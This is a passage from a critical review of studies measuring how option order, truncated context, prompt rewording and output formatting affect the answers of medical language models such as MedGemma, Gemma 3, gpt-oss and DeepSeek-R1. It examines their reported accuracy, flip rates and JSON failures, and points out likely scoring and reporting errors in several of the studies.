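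Option-probability scoring selects the answer letter with the highest probability under the model, so there is no written reply to interpret. Its accuracy was 51.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model, higher than with any of the five prompts, and 64.5% for the 27-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions.

Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the models contain more knowledge than their written answers show. That is possible, but it is odd that choosing the most probable option letter scored 4.2 points higher than the direct prompt. At temperature zero, a written reply starts with the most probable token, so if that token is an answer letter, both methods must choose the same letter. Yet the two methods must have disagreed on at least a tenth of the questions, because the direct prompt produced far too many As, while the letters chosen by probability closely matched the distribution of right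 answers. Either many written replies did not begin with an answer letter, or the two tests used different prompts or templates.

For the larger model, the paper compares the 64.5% with a score of 38.2% for written answers, but the 38.2% comes from a different test, PubMedQA. The paper gives no score for this model's written answers on MedMCQA. On that test, Google reports 74.2% for the text-only version, with extra computation for each answer, and 70.2% for a version that also reads images. Option-probability scoring therefore did better than the prompts in this study but worse than the ones Google used. It also produces no explanation that a doctor could check.

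### Voting over several orders

Asking a model the same question several times, with the options in different places, can separate its preference for a letter from its preference for an option. In the invented example below, the question is which nerve injury causes wrist drop, and the right answer is the radial nerve. The model leans towards both the radial nerve and the letter A.

| Order | A | B | C | D | Option chosen |
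|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radial 65% | Ulnar 14% | Median 12% | Axillary 9% | Radial |
| 2 | Ulnar 43% | Median 14% | Axillary 12% | Radial 31% | Ulnar |
| 3 | Median 37% | Axillary 12% | Radial 33% | Ulnar 18% | Median |
| 4 | Axillary 31% | Radial 34% | Ulnar 19% | Median 16% | Radial |

In a majority vote, the program translates each letter back into the option it stood for and counts the options. Radial gets two votes and wins. The program can also average the probabilities:

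P(option) = (1/K) × Σ pₖ(letter of that option in order k)

K is the number of orders, which is four here. The averages are 41% for radial, 24% for ulnar, 20% for median and 16% for axillary. Each option appears in each position once, so the preference for A helps all four equally.

Sadanandan and Behzadan gave MedGemma 1,000 questions with the answer options in four different orders, then took a majority vote over its written answers. Voting scored 49.0%, against an average of 45.1% for a single order. But the original order scored 47.6% on the full question set, and the gain over that is small and could be due to chance. The original order probably raises the model's score, because A is both the letter it chooses most often and the most common right answer.

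Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, found similar gains from averaging probabilities over four answer orders. They tested two small Qwen3 models on 1,200 general questions. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 54.8% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the one with 1.7 billion. The method requires four runs for every question.

The study also matters to hospitals that quantize a model to fit it on a cheaper graphics card. Simple rounding to 4 bits raised the share of order pairs that produced different answers from 42% to 64% in the smaller model and from 28% to 34% in the larger one. Better quantization methods may do less damage, but the results of an order test on the full-precision model may not hold for the compressed one.

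### Did the letter change, or the option?

The 59.1% flip rate comes from a separate experiment in which Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the answer options in four ways. It is the average of the four flip rates in the table below, all for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is calculated as described under the table.

| Change | Accuracy | Flip rate | Accuracy expected with an outdated answer key |
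|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | – | 47.6% |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% | 25.0% |
| Every option moves by one place | 20.2% | 72.9% | 17.5% |
| Every option moves by two places | 21.9% | 69.7% | 17.5% |
| Only wrong options change places | 47.6% | 36.1% | 47.6% |

An accuracy of 20.2% is hard to believe, because a model would have to systematically pick wrong answers to score that low. Guessing would give 25%, and always answering A would give at least 21% after either rotation.

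Scoring the reordered options against the old answer key would produce such figures if MedGemma chose the same answer regardless of order. After a rotation, every right choice has a new letter and counts as wrong. About a third of the wrong choices, which make up 52.4% of the total, move to the right answer's old letter and count as right, so the score would be 52.4 / 3, or 17.5%. After a random shuffle, any option has a one in four chance of getting the letter in the old key, so the score would be 25%. Swapping only the wrong options leaves the key valid and the score unchanged. The reported accuracies are close to this pattern in every row.

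The voting experiment makes it very unlikely that MedGemma kept to the original letter for each question, which would produce the same accuracies even with correct scoring. To do so, the model would have had to memorise the old answer letters, because it sees only the new order. In the voting experiment, the paper says that the program translated letters back into options, and the four orders averaged 45.1% with a standard deviation of only 1.7 points. If reordering really reduced accuracy to between 20% and 27%, four orders could hardly average more than 32%.

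Cocchieri and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they always put the right answer at D, MedGemma's accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 57.8% to 52.2%. This 5.6-point loss is still a problem, but it is much smaller than 27.4 points.

It is harder to tell whether the flip rate has the same fault. The paper defines a flip as a change in the model's "prediction", which could mean the letter or the option. In the invented example, going from order 1 to order 2 changes only the option, and going from order 1 to order 4 changes only the letter. Only the first is a real change of answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) therefore counts a flip only when the chosen option changes.

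The paper's example of a flip does follow this rule. MedGemma answered B to a question about the arteries of the nose, and answered B again after the correct option moved from B to A. With the mistake described above, however, the program would have recorded no flip and a correct answer, so the example and the table may not come from the same calculation. The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of swapping the wrong options, reporting a drop of 8.9 points in accuracy in the text and no drop in the table.

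If the program counted changes of letter, a model that ignored the order of the options would have a flip rate of 100% after a rotation, and a high rate would be a good sign. MedGemma's rate of 72.9% would then mean that it chose the same letter, and so a different option, on at least 27% of the questions.

The voting experiment gives a better estimate of how often two answer orders lead the model to pick different options. Sadanandan and Behzadan report an average agreement of 70.0% between the four orders, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points. They don't define agreement, but these figures fit the share of orders that produced a question's most common answer, such as three out of four. If that is what they measured, every mixture of unanimous and split votes that matches both figures puts the estimate between 43% and 52%.

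MedGemma 4B is therefore probably very sensitive to option order, even though the evidence for the 59.1% figure is unsound. Accuracy falls by much less than the share of answers that change, because many answers switch from one wrong option to another or from wrong to right. A doctor who used the model would still see its answer change about half the time when the options were reordered, at least on exam questions this hard for the model. The study didn't test the larger model's sensitivity to order.

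### Why order matters, and what voting leaves unsolved

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), an early study of the problem, attributes answer flips to uncertainty between the leading options combined with a preference for certain positions. It also notes that the preferred position depends on the question.

Ok and colleagues found support for the role of uncertainty in 41 open-weight models on 12 tests. Models with higher accuracy flipped much less often (a correlation of −0.95), and within a test the flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. They also showed that uneven use of the letters is the product of two separate quantities:

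unevenness = flip rate × skew

Here the flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes when the options rotate, and the skew measures how strongly the answers to those questions favour particular letters. A model that flips often but spreads its answers evenly over the letters will have almost no position bias. The near-zero bias that Sadanandan and Behzadan report for option-probability scoring therefore doesn't show that the method is stable. To show that, they would have had to repeat the scoring with the options reordered.

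The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. Dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter reduces the skew but prevents hardly any flips. Combining each answer order with its reverse cut the number of questions that flipped by about a third, but partly because the model now chose the same wrong option each time. Votes can agree and still be wrong, as when Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer about the beta-blocker five times.

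Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that medical training might even worsen position bias, but Cocchieri and colleagues' results only weakly support this. When the right answer was always at D, MedGemma lost 5.6 points on MedMCQA and the ordinary Gemma 3 4B lost 2.1, a difference that could be due to chance. A clearer weakness appeared when the researchers replaced the right option with "None of the provided options", and MedGemma scored 4.8% compared with Gemma 3's 13.3%. A model that almost always picks a listed disease would be risky wherever a doctor's list might leave out the right one.

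### Cutting the context

Hospital software often has to shorten a document to fit a model's input limit. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested how this affects MedGemma by giving it different parts of the abstract for each of PubMedQA's 1,000 labelled questions.

| Text provided | 4B accuracy | 27B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole abstract | 45.8% | 38.2% |
| Last half | 44.5% | – |
| Results only | 41.9% | 40.0% |
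| Five sentences sharing most words with the question | 40.1% | – |
| No abstract | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| Middle half | 33.9% | – |
| Background only | 28.9% | 19.8% |
| First half | 13.8% | 23.4% |

In the paper's methods and results table, "back-truncated" means keeping the last half of the abstract, which preserved 97% of the smaller model's accuracy. But in the discussion, it means removing the last half, and the researchers advise hospitals to cut text from the end. The table's other rows support the first meaning, since accuracy was nearly as high with the results alone as with the whole abstract, and low with only the background. Following the advice would therefore delete the findings and keep the introduction.

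All these scores are suspiciously low. Google reports 73.4% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 76.8% for the larger one on 500 PubMedQA questions, again with step-by-step reasoning. About 55% of the expert answers in PubMedQA are "yes", so always answering "yes" would have scored higher than either model did when given the whole abstract. Something probably went wrong in the prompt, the template or the way the answers were read, and it may have affected some rows more than others.

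The model may have scored 13.8% with the first half of the abstract because it nearly always answered "maybe". Only about 11% of the expert answers are "maybe", so answering that way would give a similar score. "Maybe" is a sensible reply when the results are missing, but the test would usually mark it wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the model gave each answer. The position of the cut may matter too, because accuracy was 30.3% when the researchers cut the abstract at the end of a sentence, although they don't say which half they kept.

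## Three locally run models in simulated emergencies

Unlike a multiple-choice exam question, an emergency requires a doctor to weigh several diagnoses, start treatment before settling on one, and reconsider as results arrive. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, measured how much small changes to a prompt affected models' answers in simulated emergencies and whether software could read those answers. The study did not measure whether any diagnosis or action was correct, or whether a changed answer would have harmed a patient.

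The three models, all from 2025, were DeepSeek-R1 14B (one of the smaller versions), Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B. Harada ran them at 4-bit precision on a workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card, using Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Harada set the temperature to 0.2, which left some randomness in the replies, and limited each reply to 1,000 tokens.

The six invented cases all involve the heart or lungs. In one, pneumonia develops into sepsis, and in another, a blood clot in the lungs leads to shock. Each case unfolds in three stages, and the earlier stages stay in the conversation. A neutral baseline prompt was compared with 20 variants that changed features such as politeness, punctuation, urgency, length or attitude to risk. Each prompt ran three times under each of three sets of instructions: a standard set (BASE), one that encouraged a steady style and evidence-based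 reporting (STABLE), and one with an internal check for abrupt switches in how a model answers (WOBBLEv2). Each model gave 1,134 replies under each set of instructions.

### Probabilities for diagnoses and actions

At each stage the model had to return a JSON record with a probability for each of ten diagnoses and eight actions. The record below is invented and much shorter than a real one.

```
{
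  "diagnoses": {"pneumonia": 0.55, "sepsis": 0.30, "lung clot": 0.15},
  "actions": {"antibiotics": 0.40, "oxygen": 0.35, "intensive care": 0.25},
  "top_action": "oxygen",
  "evidence": ["F2", "F5"],
  "rationale": "Fever, low oxygen, falling blood pressure."
}
```

The full list of actions also included a CT scan of the lung arteries, admission to a general ward, intravenous fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure, and close monitoring. A patient with sepsis may need five of the eight at once. Harada's program rescaled the probabilities in each list to add up to 1, so a higher probability for one action lowers the others, even where a doctor would order several together. If the top action changes from oxygen to antibiotics, the patient might well get both either way.

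### Jensen-Shannon distance

To compare two such lists, Harada used the Jensen-Shannon distance. For lists p and q with average m, it is

JS(p, q) = √( ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m) ), where D(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ).

Suppose the baseline prompt (p) gives oxygen 70% and antibiotics 30%, and a reworded prompt (q) gives 40% and 60%. Their average (m) is 55% and 45%. With base-2 logarithms, D(p‖m) is 0.7 × log₂(0.70/0.55) + 0.3 × log₂(0.30/0.45), or 0.068, and D(q‖m) is 0.065. Half their sum is 0.067, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.26. The distance ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap.

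With natural logarithms, the same example gives 0.21 and the maximum is 0.83. The paper doesn't state which base it used. SciPy, a widely used scientific software library, defaults to natural logarithms, while another of Harada's 2026 studies states base 2 for a related measure. If this study used natural logarithms, its distances would be about a fifth higher on the 0-to-1 scale, but comparisons within the study would still hold.

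A distance also doesn't show whether the recommendation changed. A shift from 60/40 to 40/60 reverses the order of the two actions but produces a distance of only 0.17 (in base 2), while a shift from 95/5 to 70/30 produces a larger distance, 0.29, and leaves the same action on top.

### Actions moved more than diagnoses

Harada compared each variant's reply with the baseline reply for the same case, stage and run, and kept the pair only if both replies were valid. The mean distance is the average of the diagnosis and action distances.

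| Model | Instructions | Diagnosis distance | Action distance | Mean distance | Top action changed, final stage | Pairs kept (of 1,080) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | BASE | 0.253 | 0.359 | 0.306 | 47.1% | 845 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | STABLE | 0.248 | 0.357 | 0.303 | 53.3% | 967 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | WOBBLEv2 | 0.261 | 0.348 | 0.304 | 53.1% | 931 |
| Gemma 3 12B | BASE | 0.151 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 38.9% | 1,080 |
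| Gemma 3 12B | STABLE | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.126 | 25.3% | 1,080 |
| Gemma 3 12B | WOBBLEv2 | 0.122 | 0.204 | 0.163 | 43.3% | 1,080 |
| gpt-oss 20B | BASE | 0.157 | 0.328 | 0.243 | 58.4% | 758 |
| gpt-oss 20B | STABLE | 0.148 | 0.319 | 0.234 | 52.9% | 489 |
| gpt-oss 20B | WOBBLEv2 | 0.174 | 0.307 | 0.240 | 43.6% | 629 |

The action distance was larger than the diagnosis distance in all nine rows, by 0.045 to 0.171. Harada suggests that action lists have more dimensions and depend more on thresholds. The first reason can't be right, since there were eight actions and ten diagnoses. The second is more plausible, because a doctor can be sure of the disease and still hesitate over intensive care. Overlap between the actions may also matter, because when a patient needs four things at once, it is unclear what a probability for each should mean, and that alone may make the numbers vary.

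Some of the variants also changed the prompt's meaning, which gave the model a reason to act differently. A prompt that stresses not missing a severe illness implies a lower threshold for scans and intensive care, so it should affect actions more than diagnoses. Doctors have to judge whether a changed recommendation is a mistake. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used physicians' judgments of triage advice and found that models still lost substantial accuracy on cases where most physicians recommended the same thing for both versions. Harada's study had no clinician review, which Harada lists among its limitations.

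### How much of this is chance?

The baseline prompt ran three times on every case, so the study's data can be used to measure chance variation. But the paper compares variants with the baseline only within each run and never reports how far the three baseline replies were from one another. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of a distance of 0.3 comes from wording and how much from chance. Harada has published the data, so somebody could probably still calculate the figure.

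For each model and set of instructions, the 360 possible comparisons at the final stage also share only 18 baseline replies (six cases, three runs each). One unusual baseline reply could therefore add as many as 20 changes of top action.

Harada's other study shows how large the chance part can be. In *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes* (2026), the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose what an invented layperson would do about some symptoms. Describing the person in prose or as a list of attributes led to different actions in 79% to 82% of comparisons. But even at temperature zero, repeated runs of a single prompt produced its most common action only 53% to 57% of the time. Two runs of the same prompt must therefore have disagreed at least 43% of the time, so a good part of the 79% to 82% had nothing to do with wording. (The wording probably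 had some effect as well, since the overall mix of actions differed more between prompts than between temperature settings.)

Chance variation differs a lot between models, so a figure from one can't be applied to another. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested several models on 45 cases, ten times each. In 20 of the cases, o4-mini-high gave the right advice on some attempts and the wrong advice on others, whereas GPT-4.5-preview was either right all ten times or wrong all ten times on every case. Asking the same question again is a simple check to build in. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six commercial models on four treatment dilemmas, such as whether to give a transfusion for borderline haemoglobin, in five separate sessions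 each.

Wording probably accounts for some of the distances in Harada's table, given the earlier results from models that always chose the most probable token.

### The stabilising instruction and the worst wordings

STABLE clearly helped only Gemma, whose mean distance fell by 27%. DeepSeek's distance hardly changed, and its top action changed slightly more often at the final stage. The distance for gpt-oss fell a little, but so few of its replies were valid under STABLE that only 489 of 1,080 pairs could be compared, and the missing pairs may explain the improvement. By contrast, the safety reminders that the Mount Sinai team tested helped 19 of 20 models. WOBBLEv2 didn't consistently increase the distances.

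The worst wording differed between models. DeepSeek's answers changed most when the prompt asked for concise wording or stressed avoiding severe illness. Gemma's changed most when the prompt was framed as a clinical handover or expressed a different attitude to risk. For gpt-oss, the worst variants were an instruction to use the facts literally, a mention of time pressure and, under WOBBLEv2, a polite phrase. This ranking is weak evidence about any one phrase, because each variant had at most 18 final-stage comparisons per set of instructions and the paper names only the most extreme of the 20 variants.

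### From the first stage to the last

The mean distance was higher at the third stage than at the first in all nine combinations of model and instructions. The table shows the results under BASE.

| Model | Mean distance, stage 1 | Mean distance, stage 3 | Top action changed, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.289 | 0.313 | 50.3% | 81.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.123 | 0.234 | 4.2% | 20.8% | 38.9% |
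| gpt-oss 20B | 0.229 | 0.252 | 31.4% | 50.2% | 58.4% |

Harada concludes that small differences in wording build up over a conversation. This is plausible, since a model that recommends a scan at the first stage has that recommendation in its input at the second. The evidence is good for Gemma, whose distance nearly doubled without any lost replies, but weak for DeepSeek, whose action distance fell from 0.359 to 0.327. DeepSeek's top action changed most often at the second stage, in 81% of comparisons. The paper's headline range of 25% to 58% excludes this figure because it covers only the final stage.

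The patients also get sicker from stage to stage, and decisions about a patient in shock may be closer calls. A researcher could separate the two explanations by keeping the conversation the same for every prompt until the final stage and changing only the last message. Chance differences would also carry forward through the conversation.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) also tested diagnosis in steps. Inserting text that added no diagnostic information changed between 8.3% and 31.7% of the outcomes. The paper counted a case as changed if only one of the two versions led to a diagnosis, whereas Harada's method excludes such cases from the distances.

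### Invalid replies

The next table shows the share of replies that Harada's program rejected and how often the top action named in a valid reply also had the highest probability.

| Model | Instructions | Invalid, stage 1 | Invalid, stage 3 | Top action matches, stage 1 | Top action matches, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | BASE | 0% | 19.8% | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | STABLE | 0% | 19.3% | 95.0% | 91.5% |
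| Gemma 3 12B | BASE | 0% | 0% | 87.6% | 38.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | STABLE | 0% | 0% | 86.5% | 39.7% |
| gpt-oss 20B | BASE | 7.7% | 26.7% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | STABLE | 18.5% | 39.9% | 100% | 98.2% |

The 1,000-token limit could explain many of the invalid replies. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss write out their reasoning before they answer, and Gemma 3 doesn't. According to Ollama's documentation page *Thinking*, reasoning is on by default and can't be fully switched off in gpt-oss. The JSON record alone probably takes a few hundred tokens, so if the reasoning counts towards the same limit, long reasoning leaves too little room for it. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) reports this failure in 42 of 234 first attempts, which came back empty, and calls any allowance below 2,000 tokens unsafe for a reasoning model with a complex prompt.

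Other studies found similar losses. In *templar* (2026), which used local models to write radiology templates, 115 of 409 replies failed a strict JSON check, most of them because the text broke off. In *Same question, different history* (2026), switching off one model's reasoning raised its rate of complete answers from about 23% to about 95%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of valid replies for 62 of the 95 models in *BRIDGE*.

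gpt-oss may also have trouble with JSON for other reasons. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) allowed it 2,048 tokens in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, but 13.2% of its replies to 5,000 text questions were still unreadable. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters, which also reasons before answering, met the required format about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for gpt-oss. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) reports that gpt-oss 20B occasionally wrapped its JSON in formatting tags. A developer's blog post, *Ollama GPT-OSS Structured Output Issues* (2025), reports extra commentary and incomplete records from the same model in Ollama.

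Ollama can force a reply to follow a given structure, as its *Structured Outputs* explains, and Harada used such a constraint. If it worked, a reply that finished could hardly be malformed, which again points to the limit as the cause. But such constraints don't always produce valid replies. In *The Format Tax* (2026), they raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% across six open-weight models but did not improve accuracy.

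The size of the context window is another possible cause, because failures rose at later stages. Ollama's *Context length* gives a default of about 4,000 tokens for graphics cards with less than 24 gigabytes of memory, and Harada doesn't report changing it. Three replies of up to 1,000 tokens each would leave little room for the instructions and the case.

Harada could have narrowed this down by reporting how many invalid replies were empty, cut off or complete but malformed. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) shows why a single failure rate isn't enough. Of 681 replies from commercial models that had wrapped their JSON in formatting marks, only 48% passed once the marks were removed, and most of the others had text fields that were too long. Until someone reruns the cases with a higher limit, the 39.9% describes gpt-oss in this set-up and is weak evidence about the model in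 general.

### When the named action contradicts the probabilities

Gemma's replies were always readable, but by the final stage about 60% of them contradicted themselves like the invented record above, which names oxygen as the top action but gives antibiotics a higher probability. Some of these contradictions may be ties, since models often return rounded numbers. If oxygen and antibiotics both get 0.30, a program that takes the first of the two will report a mismatch half the time. The paper doesn't explain how ties were handled, or whether a "changed" top action means the named action or the most probable one, which usually differ for Gemma.

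A JSON structure can't prevent the named action from disagreeing with the probabilities because, as Verma points out, it can't require two fields to agree. Harada advises choosing the action with the highest probability and ignoring the named one. That makes the record consistent, but nothing in the study shows that the probabilities are the better guide to treatment. Hospital software can detect an invalid reply and ask again, but a doctor who saw only Gemma's named action would have no sign that it conflicted with the probabilities.

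## Rewording the patient's case without changing its meaning

A reworded patient case, like several of Harada's prompts, can give the model a good reason to change its answer. A changed answer is a fault only if the meaning stayed the same, and two 2026 studies tried to make sure of that in different ways. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked the reworded text. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, in *Sense and Sensitivity*, had physicians advise on both versions of a case and then looked at the cases where their advice stayed the same.

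### Checking 2,000 rewordings

Alkaeed and colleagues took 100 questions from MedQA and 100 from DiagnosisQA, another multiple-choice collection, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each case in ten ways. These included spelling out abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones, reordering a sentence, rephrasing the final question and imitating the style of a medical record. They told it not to change negation, timing, severity, side of the body, drugs, doses or numbers. The answer options kept their wording and order.

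Three natural language inference models, which estimate the probability that one text follows from another, then compared each rewording with its original. The comparison has to run in both directions because a rewording can follow from the original and still leave something out. For example, "He has a fever" follows from "He has had a fever for three days" but omits the duration, so the original doesn't follow from the rewording. A rewording passed if at least two of the three models put the probability at 0.85 or higher in both directions and found little sign of a contradiction. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed.

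GPT-5.2 and a medical model called MedLLaMA3 then checked whether each of the 1,776 rewordings kept the exact clinical meaning, and they rejected 23. A clinician read all 1,776 without seeing these results. The clinician later reread the 23 and reinstated eight, leaving 1,761.

The clinician rejected fewer than 1% of the rewordings that had passed the automatic check, so few of the remaining ones are likely to have changed the case. But only one clinician took part, and MedLLaMA3 was also one of the models under test. The paper doesn't mention anyone reviewing the 224 rewordings that failed the automatic check. Some may have kept the case's meaning in very different words, and those seem the most likely to change a model's answer, so the measured flip rates may be a little low.

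Weaker checks can let changes in meaning through. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) relied on similarity scores, which measure how close two texts are in vocabulary and topic. One of its examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

### How often the answers changed

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each model by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, so none of the changes came from chance differences between runs.

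Suppose eight rewordings of a question pass the checks and the right answer is B. A model answers B to the original and to six rewordings, and C to the other two. Its flip rate on that question is 2/8, or 25%. The researchers' worst-case measure counts a question as unstable if the model gets at least one version right and at least one wrong, as it does here. If the model had answered D instead of B each time, the flip rate would still be 25%, but the question would count as stable because every answer would be wrong.

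All figures in the table are percentages. "Unstable" is the share of questions that fail the worst-case measure.

| Model | DiagnosisQA: accuracy | Flip rate | Unstable | MedQA: accuracy | Flip rate | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46 | 13 | 25 | 29 | 11 | 15 |
| MedQwen2.5 1.5B (medical) | 42 | 14 | 26 | 29 | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64 | 13 | 30 | 40 | 17 | 36 |
| MedQwen2.5 3B (medical) | 64 | 13 | 30 | 40 | 17 | 36 |
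| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 8 | 25 | 54 | 13 | 33 |
| MedLLaMA 3.2 3B (medical) | 75 | 10 | 30 | 55 | 15 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 53 | 16 | 28 | 38 | 15 | 27 |
| BioMistral 7B (medical) | 51 | 14 | 34 | 36 | 14 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 11 | 30 | 49 | 7 | 18 |
| MedQwen2.5 7B (medical) | 79 | 10 | 30 | 52 | 13 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 | 7 | 20 | 66 | 12 | 26 |
| MedLLaMA3 8B (medical) | 69 | 9 | 24 | 51 | 16 | 29 |
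| Qwen3 8B | 73 | 10 | 28 | 56 | 12 | 32 |
| Qwen3 Biomedical 8B (medical) | 77 | 9 | 18 | 72 | 15–16 | 37 |
| Meditron3 8B (medical) | 80 | 9 | 21 | 59 | 16 | 30 |
| MediChat-Llama3 8B (medical) | 59 | 11 | 23 | 44 | 16 | 27 |

Between 7% and 17% of the rewordings changed a model's answer. A question counted as unstable if any of its roughly nine rewordings changed the answer, so the share of unstable questions was higher, at 15% to 37%.

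Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest share of unstable questions on MedQA, but it answered only 29% of the MedQA questions correctly. Gemma 2 was also consistent but often wrong in Hariprasad's study.

Rephrasing the final question changed the most answers, and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones was also disruptive, especially on MedQA. Abbreviations and switches between active and passive voice had less effect. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that read medical images. Answers flipped most often, 25% to 35% of the time, when a rewording switched between asking whether something was present and whether it was absent, and least often when it only replaced a word.

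The June study points partly the other way, since its scores fell further after changes to sentence structure than after synonym swaps. But its evidence is poor. Its conclusion describes accuracy falling from 98–99% to 94–95%, but those figures are actually the share of replies that were valid. The study calls BioLlama3, a medical model, the most robust, although that model's share of valid replies fell the furthest after structural changes, from 99.1% to 93.3%. It also doesn't explain how it obtained replies from BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, which were not designed to write them.

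Alkaeed and colleagues ran all 16 models at 4-bit precision and repeated the test at 16 bits for eight of the larger ones. They describe the effect of quantization as small, but the flip rate was higher at 4 bits in 12 of the 16 comparisons and lower in two. The average rose from about 10% at 16 bits to 12% at 4 bits. For Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA, it rose from 3% to 7%. Khan and colleagues had found the same tendency when they reordered answer options.

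### Did medical training make models steadier?

Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues called medical models especially brittle when clinicians wrote the task instructions. Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven general models with medical models of the same family and size, and found no consistent difference in flip rate. The medical model had the lower flip rate in four of the seven pairs on DiagnosisQA, but the higher rate in six of the seven on MedQA, where the medical models averaged 2.5 points higher across all pairs. Only one of the 14 differences was statistically significant, with MedQwen2.5 7B flipping 5 points more often than Qwen2.5 7B on MedQA. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

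Extra medical training seems to have barely changed MedQwen2.5 3B, which has the same rounded scores as Qwen2.5 3B throughout the table. By contrast, Qwen3 Biomedical scored 16 points higher than Qwen3 on MedQA, and it also had the most unstable questions on that test. Perhaps its training data included questions worded much like MedQA's, so it did best on the familiar wording. Accuracy on the reworded questions would help test this, but the paper gives accuracy only for the originals.

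Training on paraphrased notes can make a model much less sensitive to wording. *RetiJev* (2026) describes a pilot that trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to grade three kinds of eye assessment from written notes. After training on one standard style of note, the model scored 99.6% on new cases in that style but 83.0% on paraphrased ones. Adding one paraphrase of each training case raised accuracy on paraphrased notes to 99.5%, and on paraphrases written by a different language model from 78.1% to 97.4%. These were narrow tasks, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for open-ended diagnosis, but a hospital that trains a model on its own records could easily try adding paraphrases.

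### Could confidence have warned of it?

Here, a model's confidence is the probability of the option it chose divided by the total probability of the five answer letters. Some models were confident but usually wrong. On MedQA, Mistral 7B averaged 91% confidence and 38% accuracy, and Qwen2.5 3B averaged 90% and 40%. Across the 16 models, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.41 on DiagnosisQA and 0.18 on MedQA, and neither is statistically significant with so few models.

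Alkaeed and colleagues also measured how much each model's confidence changed when the wording changed, and found that this was only weakly related to how often its answer flipped. They conclude that confidence scores are not a reliable guide to stability.

Their evidence supports this only for choosing between models. A doctor would also want to know whether a single model's least confident answers are the ones most likely to change. The paper doesn't report that comparison, although the data should allow it. Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changed answers mostly when the two leading options had similar probabilities, so low confidence may still be a useful warning within a single model.

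### Physicians as the comparison

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues used Reddit posts, messages from invented cancer patients, exam cases and short cases written to test clinical judgement. For each one, a physician or model answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

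GPT-4o reworded the cases in up to four ways. It swapped the patient's gender, removed all signs of gender, made the tone more emotional (the paper calls this "colorful") or made the patient sound less certain. It made the last two changes only to the forum posts and cancer messages.

Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience provided 7,356 annotations. Three of them read each version of a case, and no physician read more than one version of the same case. The physicians' majority answer on the original version served as the correct answer for every version. Each model ran three times per case, and its majority answer was used.

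The table shows accuracy on the original cases and the change after rewording, in percentage points. The changes cover only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The gender and tone columns average the paper's detailed results over the three questions.

| | Accuracy on originals | Gender changes | Tone changes | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
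| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −1.8 | −5.4 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | −10.4 | −15.5 | −13.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −2.0 | −4.9 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1% | −14.9 | −13.6 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | −3.1 | +0.5 | −1.3 |

If the physicians' majority answer was right for both versions of each case, at least two of the three physicians were right each time, so their accuracy could not fall below 67%. Much of the steadiness in their score therefore comes from how the cases were selected.

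Without that selection, the gap between physicians and the steadier models nearly disappears. When GPT-4o rewrote the forum posts to be more emotional, accuracy fell by 5.0 points for the physicians, 5.3 for Llama and MedGemma, 10.1 for GPT-4o, 12.0 for DeepSeek and 14.4 for Qwen. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the physicians, because each had helped decide which answers to the original posts were right. The evidence that models are more sensitive than physicians is good for Qwen and GPT-4o and weak for Llama.

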